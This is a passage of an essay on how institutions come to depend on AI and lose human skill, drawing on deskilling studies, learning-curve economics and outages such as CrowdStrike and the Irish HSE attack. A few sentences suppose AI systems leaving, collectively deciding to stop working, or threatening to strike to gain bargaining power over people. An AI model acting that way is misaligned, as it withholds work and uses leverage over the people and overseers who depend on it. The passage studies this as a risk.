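Managers can foresee their institutions becoming dependent on AI and still let it happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of why, argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

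Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to rivals that don't. Companies that keep a fallback for their AI are at the same disadvantage. Two delivery companies might each have £100 million of sales and £97 million of costs, but one spends another £2 million a year on staff who can plan routes by hand. If its rival cuts prices by 2 per cent and it has to match them, the rival makes £1 million, while the company with the extra staff loses £1 million.

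A company that kept a fallback would do very well on the day the AI failed, since it would be the only one delivering anything. If failures were common, the profits might pay for the fallback. But the company would have to survive until a failure came, and a government might not let it charge high prices for food in an emergency.

Most of the benefit of a fallback also goes to other people. A company that thinks only of its own profits will pay for one if

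f < pL

where f is the yearly cost of the fallback, p is the chance each year of needing it, and L is what the company itself would lose without it. Society should want the fallback if f < pH, where H is everyone's losses together. Suppose a water company could keep a fallback for £5 million a year and has a 1-in-50 chance each year of needing it. The company would lose £100 million in a failure, and everyone together would lose £5 billion. The fallback is then worth £2 million a year to the company and £100 million a year to society. The company won't buy it, even though it would be a bargain for society.

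Bankruptcy makes the gap wider, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Other companies' neglect also widens it, because each institution that gives up its fallback makes everyone else's a little less useful. For example, a hospital that can run its wards on paper benefits less from that ability if the waterworks has no fallback and the taps run dry.

If people expect AI to take over a job, employers stop training people for it and students choose other careers, even before the AI works. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A 20-year-old would be taking a risk by starting a long apprenticeship in grid control today, even if the grid will need controllers for another 15 years. The skill could become scarce before the AI is ready, and the shortage would then be a reason to use the AI early.

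A government could require every company to keep a fallback, so that none gained a domestic advantage by going without one. But its exporters would still face foreign rivals, and governments also compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give AI more power. Growiec and Prettner argue that slow human decisions would hold back growth so much that someone would eventually stop waiting for them.

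This argument is strong for armies and for goods traded across borders, but much weaker for the services people would miss first. Nobody in Britain can buy grid control, sewage treatment or ambulances from a cheaper supplier in another country. NESO, Britain's grid operator, has budgeted £12.8 million over two years to keep its old balancing systems working and then shut them down, which is less than 25p per household per year. Keeping them properly up to date would cost more and require staff, but a regulator could decide that the fallback was worth paying for, since NESO has no competitor to undercut it.

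Sienicki and Sienicki also doubt that competition always reduces safety, because legal liability, coordination between companies, and the commercial value of reliability can all increase it. These pressures work best against failures that people have seen before, such as plane crashes, which airlines know would hurt their business. No company has yet lost customers because a superintelligence left.

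### The switch nobody can afford to use

Dependence also makes the decision to use AI harder to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that has the legal right to turn off its AI, and physical access to the machines, but no workable alternative, so it can't turn the AI off without serious disruption. They think the important question is whether people could take the work back in practice. They don't regard this outcome as inevitable, since an organisation can keep independent fallbacks and skilled staff.

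A government that depends on an AI too heavily to shut it down, even when it has become dangerous, would face the same problem if the AI left of its own accord. Dependence also weakens people's bargaining position if the AI threatens to go on strike.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about what happens if AI stays. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. AI's departure would interrupt that progress.

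If AI left, people might regain control of institutions that don't meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the economy becomes so devoted to AI's own activities that it no longer maintains the infrastructure people need to survive. People who took over such an economy might have excellent chip factories but very few working tractors.

### How far this had gone by late 2026

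Surveys usually ask whether people use AI, which is much easier to answer than whether they could manage without it. Many of the figures are a year or two old, so current use is probably higher.

**Software** is probably the furthest along. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 84 per cent were using AI tools or planning to, and about half of the professionals used them every day. If the tools vanished, existing programs would keep running. Most experienced programmers learned to write code without AI, so new software would still arrive, though more slowly, and companies could survive the delay. The danger is greatest for code that AI wrote and nobody has read carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that developers who supervise coding agents can become so distant from the code that they struggle to fix even simple problems. If such a program controlled a hospital's drug orders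 and broke, the hospital might already be dependent in the strict sense.

**Power grids** depend heavily on computers but much less on AI. The British and Californian systems are both in daily use, but Britain's AI scheduling adviser is not yet available, and California's AI agents review requests that people used to review by hand. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* describes its system, which lets AI agents run simulations for grid planners, as a first step.

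In **finance**, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 per cent of British firms used AI, but that only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Computers trade far faster than people can, so nobody could take over that job by hand. But people don't need shares to change hands in microseconds, and a slower market would be adequate for most purposes. It would be a disaster if a bank couldn't process wages for a month, but that work mostly runs on conventional software rather than AI.

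Medicine has many AI products, but doctors still work alongside them. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. Radiologists can still read scans without help, so losing the software would mostly lengthen queues. The loss would be more serious for a hospital that had used the time saved to employ fewer radiologists, but the number of authorised devices doesn't show how many hospitals have done this.

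Warehouses are the clearest example of buildings designed around machines. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed a million robots, and it uses an AI model to coordinate their movements. In many of its warehouses, the robots carry shelves to the workers, so the shelves can stand in dense blocks with little room to walk between them. If the control software failed, the company couldn't just send people in to collect goods by hand. But a simpler program could probably still run the robots, though less efficiently, as earlier programs did, and other warehouses still have aisles for people to walk through.

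These figures are good evidence that AI is widely used, but only weak evidence that institutions depend on it. In the strongest cases of dependence, institutions rely on ordinary computers, and they would rely on AI in the same way if it replaced the software that runs those computers.

### Why weather forecasters are still there

Weather forecasting has adopted AI quickly but kept its physics-based models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Human forecasters compare the models, judge which to trust, and issue the warnings. If every AI weather model disappeared tonight, forecasters could still produce tomorrow's forecast, though it would be somewhat worse.

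The weather centre has a fallback partly by luck. Its AI model needs a description of the current atmosphere, which the centre produces with its physics-based system. The model was also trained on records of past weather that physics-based models had helped to reconstruct over several decades. The centre therefore has to keep the older system running to supply the AI model, and can fall back on it with little extra effort. Forecasters also find out every day whether their forecasts were right, so they have good reason to keep comparing the two systems.

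Weather services may not always keep running physics-based models. Researchers have already built AI models that forecast directly from raw observations. If those become good enough, a weather service could save a lot of money by switching off its physics-based model, and would then have to decide whether to pay for a fallback.

### The case for worrying less

AI could also make institutions easier for people to run. NESO's old balancing functions are spread over at least half a dozen systems that it describes as fragmented and hard to integrate. A single modern platform may be much easier to understand and repair. As part of its AI programme, NESO planned a searchable map of the roles, tools and data involved in balancing the grid. In California, according to Khuhro, looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes, and the answer includes citations. NESO also plans a simulator,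 due by March 2027, where control-room staff can practise whole emergencies.

A capable AI could do far more of this documentation and training. It could write manuals that nobody had time to write, find a valve missing from the plans, and teach 1,000 apprentices at once. A patient tutor might even have saved the people in Forster's story. People would need to keep copies of the manuals that they could read without the AI, and do enough of the work themselves to know whether the manuals were right. But the same competitive pressure applies, because the effort of simplifying a system for human readers could go into making it faster.

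The other reassuring argument is that dependence is normal, and that an institution couldn't function if it avoided every useful thing it might lose. Rich countries have relied on electricity for about a century and couldn't go back to gaslight and horses quickly enough if it failed. Few people think they should have refused it, and electricity has saved many more lives than blackouts have taken.

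The comparison with electricity is a good argument against treating all dependence as a mistake. But when a power station fails, another can usually replace it, and engineers understand both. Hospitals also keep diesel generators. Institutions that depend on superintelligent AI may have no such fallback, because the AI systems could all share a design that only they understand, and could all decide to stop working.

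## How human skill fades when machines do the work

If the AI in a power grid's control room stopped, the people on shift would have to do a job they had mostly been watching. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people, who mostly have to notice when something has gone wrong and take over. That is the hardest part of the job, and people are out of practice because the machine now does the easy parts that used to maintain their skills.

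### Years of watching

According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator can move a process to a new setting, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who was an expert ten years ago may have only a beginner's skill when taking over from the automatic controls. Something is usually wrong with the plant at that point, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

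Operators who only watch also lose track of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because they can copy out a reading without taking it in.

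In 1983, many of the people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a worry that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators wouldn't have. She suggests that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, although nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Operators get little practice at handling faults when a system fails only once every ten years, so the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training. An AI that had run a country's grid for twenty years without a fault would be an extreme case.

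Evidence from airline pilots suggests that mental skills fade faster than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off much of the automation. Most could still fly by hand fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

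In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 studies of people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. They measured the loss with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). A d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The average loss was 0.1 within a day and 1.4 after more than a year, when a typical person did worse than about 92 per cent of people had done before the break. Many of these people had only just learned the skill, though, and a pilot with 20 years of practice should forget more slowly.

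### Losing a skill or never having it

Broadly, deskilling means that people lose an ability, or never gain it, because a machine does the work for them. Medical writers often use the word only for the loss and call the failure to learn "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", in which people learn something wrong from an AI's mistakes. *Flight rules for clinical AI* argues that never-skilling and mis-skilling are the more fundamental concerns for young doctors, who have trained with AI around them.

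In the imaginary country, AI has run the grid for twenty years. If careers last forty years and the grid company has hired at a steady rate, half of its operators have never done the job without AI. The other half last did it twenty years ago. In another twenty years, nobody on the staff will have done it. People usually relearn a lost skill faster than beginners learn it, so the country will find it harder to regain the skill as the older half retire, even if no individual's ability changes.

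To find out whether experts lose a skill, researchers have to test the same experts before and after a period with AI. To find out whether AI stops people from learning a skill, they can give it to some beginners and withhold it from others. There is much more evidence on beginners, probably because a classroom experiment can be done in an afternoon, while following experts through their careers would take decades.

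### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the clinics installed an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

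Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, with the AI off, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients instead of 145. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

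Lost skill isn't the only possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra work might be responsible. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for how tired the doctors were. They also note that the largest falls were at the two clinics that started with the highest rates, which may partly reflect an unusually good few months beforehand.

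Another result from the study weakens the case that lost skill was the only cause. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent on their own a few months earlier. After adjustment, this difference could have been due to chance. It would fit with deskilling if the AI only partly made up for the skill the doctors had lost, but a heavier workload would also explain it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

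A longer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
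|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. But the less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

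The result for the experienced doctors is less reassuring than it looks. Its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The AI also hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working without it. They suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had perhaps come to rely on AI without losing the underlying skill. That would be good news for a hospital whose AI vanished, although the experiments cover only months of AI use and are weak evidence about the effects of decades.

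The total number of adenomas doctors find may also be a poor measure of the skill patients most need, which is finding serious growths. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, discusses a three-year Japanese study in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI didn't decline. Doctors working without AI also found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those using it. The letter suggests that this is because AI draws doctors' attention to small, trivial growths and away from serious ones.

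### When the help disappears

Studies of learners provide clearer evidence, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a 2023 trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books, some had a chatbot like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutor that used the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints instead of answers.

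Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the book-only classes in practice, then 17 per cent worse in the exam. Pupils with the tutor did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same in the exam. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that many pupils simply asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and so missed the practice. This seems to have done more harm than the chatbot's errors, although it was right only 51 per cent of the time when asked for the answer to a practice problem. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot still thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

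A similar thing happened to professional programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), working at Anthropic, asked 52 people to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the gap as 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

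The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would most need if an AI left them with software that didn't work. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who let it write all the code averaged 39 per cent, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix their code averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the most curious or capable may have asked the best questions.

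AI can also affect whether people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension, on 1,222 people recruited online. Some had help from GPT-5, which would give the answer to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI got fewer right in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment this difference could easily have been chance.

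The first fractions experiment had a flaw. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but people with AI could solve them without understanding fractions. As a result, they excluded 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the effect was less than half as large.

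| Test taken without AI | People | Gap in average score | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish exam after an ordinary chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Nearly 1,000 in the whole trial | −5 points | −0.2 |
| Turkish exam after a tutor that gave hints | As above | −0.4 points | 0.0 |
| Programming quiz (Shen and Tamkin) | 52 | −15 points | −0.74 |
| Fractions, first experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 305 | −17 points | −0.45 |
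| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | −6 points | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | −13 points | −0.42 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and the d values for Turkey are the gap divided by the standard deviation of the book-only classes.

None of these experiments shows an established skill fading, since adults don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The people with AI had done fewer problems themselves, so they were less warmed up and had perhaps come to expect quick answers. All the tests came right after people lost the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. Liu and colleagues also paid people the same however well they did, while grid operators in a blackout would have much stronger reasons to keep trying. The experiments are better evidence for never-skilling, because a trainee who misses this practice every day for years doesn't learn the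 skill in the first place.

AI can also teach people well. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people. Those given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent in mathematics, while those without help improved by 1.85 per cent. Hints written by human tutors did no better than ChatGPT's.

A country could therefore use AI to train more grid operators than it has now, and train them better. But the AI tutor tested in Turkey, which was designed to protect learning, greatly raised pupils' practice scores without making them better at working alone. The country would have to check that its operators could do the job with the AI off.

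### Factories forget too

An organisation's know-how is more than the sum of its employees' skills. It includes who to ask about a problem, the order in which a team does things, and a jig that somebody built to hold a part steady. Economists measure it through the learning curve, the tendency of a factory to need fewer hours of labour for each unit as it makes more of them. To allow for forgetting, they treat experience as a stock that leaks:

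K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

K is the stock of experience, q is the number of units made in month t, and λ is the share of last month's experience that the factory keeps. If λ is 1, the factory loses no experience.

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. They estimated λ, the share of experience a yard keeps from one month to the next, at about 0.75. A yard that stopped building would keep 0.75¹², or 3 per cent, of its experience after a year. Peter Thompson returned to the same ships with better data in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and found a much slower loss of 3.6 to 5.7 per cent a month, which would leave roughly half to two-thirds after a year. Lanier Benkard's estimate for Lockheed's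 TriStar airliner, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), is similar, with about 61 per cent left after a year.

A factory that loses 39 per cent of its experience loses less than 39 per cent of its output. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of experience cuts the hours per unit by a fifth. On that basis, a factory that kept 61 per cent of its experience would need about 17 per cent more hours per aircraft, and one that kept only 3 per cent would need about three times the original hours. Both could still build aircraft, at least if some of the old staff came back.

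Organizations seem to lose more skill when staff leave than when the remaining staff get out of practice. Guy David and Tanguy Brachet's *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) measured the two effects separately among ambulance crews and found that turnover had twice the effect of individuals getting rusty. This suggests that an institution that gives its experts other work when AI takes over their jobs keeps much of their skill, and that it loses the most when it lets them go.

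These studies are about companies that kept making things with machines designed for people. A company that handed production to AI would stop adding to its human experience, so q would be zero even while the factory was busy. If the AI also redesigned the factory, much of people's remaining experience would be with equipment that no longer existed.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Good records can't fully solve this, because some of what people know is tacit knowledge, know-how that they pass on by practice and never fully put into words. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that even nuclear weapons depend on it. Their paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, draws on the history of the bomb and on interviews with American designers.

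The basic physics of nuclear weapons is public, and designers had powerful computer programs. But the programs only approximated an explosion, so designers had to judge how far to trust them when a new weapon differed from those already tested. They learned this judgement over years of working with older designers and seeing how tests turned out. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped and no new generation learned this judgement, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it.

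Part of their evidence is how long other countries took to repeat what the United States had done. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in the spring of 1943, and its first bomb exploded 27 months later. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but didn't explode its copy until August 1949. Britain took from January 1947 to October 1952, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The delays show that a good description still leaves much work to do before a bomb is built, but they aren't a clean test of tacit knowledge, because both countries first had to make plutonium.

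Even if nuclear weapons were "uninvented", people would still know that a bomb was possible, which the first designers didn't, and they could buy far better instruments and computers. A crude bomb would be much easier to reinvent than a modern warhead.

The United States later lost a small piece of this knowledge. In the 2000s it needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish some of its warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how workers made it in the 1980s, and that nearly all the staff with the relevant expertise had retired or left. When engineers recreated the process, the product didn't work properly. According to Los Alamos, the old raw material had contained an essential impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even thorough interviews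 with them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

An AI that ran a factory could keep far better records than people did in the 1980s, including the impurities in every batch. Those records would help in a case like Fogbank, but less with judgement. Bainbridge warns that people who learn about a plant in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand much of it or remember it.

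### How many learners a skill needs

The number of people learning a skill may affect whether it survives. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mathematical model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most of them fall short. A few get lucky or have a good idea and do better than the person they copied, and the best of these becomes the one everybody copies next. The average skill changes in each generation by

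Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- Δz̄ is the change in average skill, z̄, from one generation to the next.
- α is how far below the expert the most common attempt falls. It is larger for skills that are harder to copy.
- β is how much the attempts vary. A larger β means more bad copies, but also more that beat the original.
- ε is about 0.577, a mathematical constant (Euler's) that comes from the bell-like but lopsided curve Henrich uses for the attempts.
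- N is the number of learners, and ln N is its natural logarithm.

The first term lowers skill because copying is imperfect. The second raises it because the best of many attempts is likely to be better than the best of a few. Since N appears only through its logarithm, any tenfold fall in the number of learners, whether from a million to 100,000 or from 1,000 to 100, lowers Δz̄ by β ln 10, or about 2.3β, in every generation.

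Skill holds steady when the two terms balance, which happens at

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

With invented values of α, and β set to 1, the results are as follows.

| | Learners needed to hold steady | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | With 400 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy skill (α = 5) | 83 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Harder skill (α = 7) | 616 | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Very hard skill (α = 10) | 12,400 | −1.1 | −3.4 |

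When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 400, people keep getting better at the easy skill but start to lose the harder one. They were already losing the very hard one, and now lose it three times as fast. But simpler versions of a skill are easier to copy, so α falls as people simplify, and the skill can settle at a level that 400 learners can sustain.

N is the number of people who learn the skill, which can be far smaller than the population. If AI took over grid control and nine-tenths of the trainees chose other careers, N would fall to a tenth of its previous value even if the population stayed the same.

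### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians seemed to have lost some of their technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 Aboriginal people lived there. They used about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people on the mainland did. Archaeologists have found bone tools and the remains of fish meals from earlier periods, but few from after about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued that isolation had reduced the number of people Tasmanians could learn from, so their more complicated skills decayed while the simple ones survived.

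Other evidence gives the idea some support. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Pacific island societies in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The pattern is loose, though. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, fewer than Tikopia, with 1,500. In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues found that larger groups playing a computer game were better at preserving and improving designs for an arrowhead and a fishing net.

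Critics doubt both the history and the model. Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), argued that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for where they lived. He found that among hunter-gatherers generally, tool complexity depended on the environment and the risk of going hungry, and that population size explained little. People may also stop making something because they no longer need it. Tasmanians had less reason to fish when they could get plenty of seal and shellfish, and they may never have had some of the tools they supposedly lost.

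Krist Vaesen and colleagues went further in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), arguing that the model links population to skill only under implausible conditions and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological evidence. They reject, for example, the assumption that everyone learns from the most skilled person in the population. In small societies, children learn much from their parents, so a brilliant toolmaker across the island makes little difference to them. Henrich and several co-authors replied that the critics had misunderstood the theory and overlooked experiments that support it. The dispute continues, and Tasmania is too uncertain a case to settle it.

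The assumption that learners copy the best practitioner is more realistic for a modern profession, because a trainee can watch recordings of an expert on another continent. But unlike the population in the model, modern professions have textbooks, measuring instruments and exams, so a skill can survive a generation with few good practitioners. Some very small professions, such as the makers of large telescope mirrors, have improved greatly with far fewer than 616 people. The model is therefore a poor way to predict when a country would forget how to run its power grid.

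The model is more useful for seeing what AI might change. Handing work to AI reduces N, the number of apprentices, while a good AI tutor might reduce α by making an expert's skill easier to copy. To make up for a tenfold fall in N, the tutor would have to cut α by 2.3β, and the apprentices would have to be able to teach the next generation after the tutor had gone.

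## What happened when automated systems were suddenly removed

Investigators have recorded what people did when chatbots, airline computers, hospital records, electricity and driverless taxis became unavailable without warning. No country has yet lost an AI that it couldn't manage without.

These cases are mainly evidence about the first days of a loss, when people find out which of their fallbacks work. They can't show how a permanent loss would end, because in all of them experts who understood the system were still at work, spare parts and outside help were available, and the system came back after anything from a few hours to about four months. Most of the systems were also ordinary software, not advanced AI.

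### Losing a chatbot

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Its maker, OpenAI, restored access about four weeks later, after responding to the complaints.

The block let economists measure how much programmers had been relying on the chatbot. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a public record of what its users do and when. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used this record to compare Italian users with Austrian and French ones before and after the block. It reported that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

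They used "output" to mean software releases, which are finished versions that other people can install. On a typical day 2.4 per cent of users published one, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and three broader measures of those users' activity showed no clear change.

The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 users and found no overall fall in output. People with newer accounts were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and small tasks), though the evidence for this is weaker.

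Perhaps ChatGPT had been wasting beginners' time. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code. Within days, Italians were searching far more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

*Beyond Code* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about beginners, finding that a ban on ChatGPT made them 15.2 per cent less productive and that they hadn't fully recovered four weeks after it ended. Both studies measure experience by the age of a programmer's GitHub account, which is crude because a veteran can open a new one. Both found that experienced programmers mostly carried on as before. But AI coding tools have improved greatly since 2023, and a similar block today would take away much more help.

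AI service outages have been shorter. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT partly failed for more than ten hours after a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. The company's engineers had to reconnect them.

A shorter outage that November is more worrying for anyone who plans to switch suppliers. A fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, stopped many people from reaching either ChatGPT or its competitor Claude for about three hours, although the AI models themselves hadn't failed. Someone who kept Claude as a fallback for ChatGPT could have lost both, perhaps without knowing that they relied on the same company. The chance of such a shared cause is *c* in the earlier formula for several suppliers stopping together.

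### Seventy-eight minutes, then ten days

CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. The software has deep access to Windows so that it can catch attacks early, which means a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, but more than eight million devices had crashed by then, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

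Withdrawing the update didn't repair those computers, because many crashed again before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of installations of the affected type were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the recovery was almost complete.

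Delta Air Lines returned to normal on Thursday 25 July, four days after most other large American airlines had nearly recovered from the CrowdStrike outage (Fortune, 2024). On Monday 22 July, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, while United, American and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200. Delta estimated that the outage cost it $380 million in revenue and $170 million in other costs, according to Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*. That is about $79,000 for each of its 7,000 cancelled flights, before subtracting $50 million of fuel that Delta didn't burn.

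United and American had suffered the same crash. Delta's particular problem was that its crew-tracking software couldn't keep up with the changes once cancellations began. Even after its computers are working again, an airline can't fly if it doesn't know where its pilots are. In the imaginary country, food deliveries could stay in chaos for days after engineers restarted the AI, because the trucks and drivers would be in the wrong places.

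Southwest and Alaska didn't use CrowdStrike and cancelled relatively few flights, according to Fortune. They were more lucky than well prepared, since their own security suppliers could have made a similar mistake. But passengers benefited because the airlines hadn't all bought the same product.

### Irish hospitals go back to paper

In May 2021, the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, lost nearly all its computer systems at once. An employee had opened an infected spreadsheet two months earlier, and criminals had been moving through the network ever since. In the early hours of 14 May, they encrypted HSE files. The HSE switched off all its systems, including undamaged ones, to stop the attack from spreading. The criminals later demanded almost $20 million to unlock the files, but the HSE refused to pay.

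PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review, reports that staff in Ireland's health service lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, payroll, email and networked phones. They turned to pen and paper, fax machines and mobile phones. On the first day, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services.

Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, held focus groups with 36 of the staff. Many employees had never kept records on paper, and more experienced colleagues had to train them. This was never-skilling on a small scale. The hospitals coped because some people still remembered how to keep paper records, but most of those people would have retired if the attack had come twenty years later.

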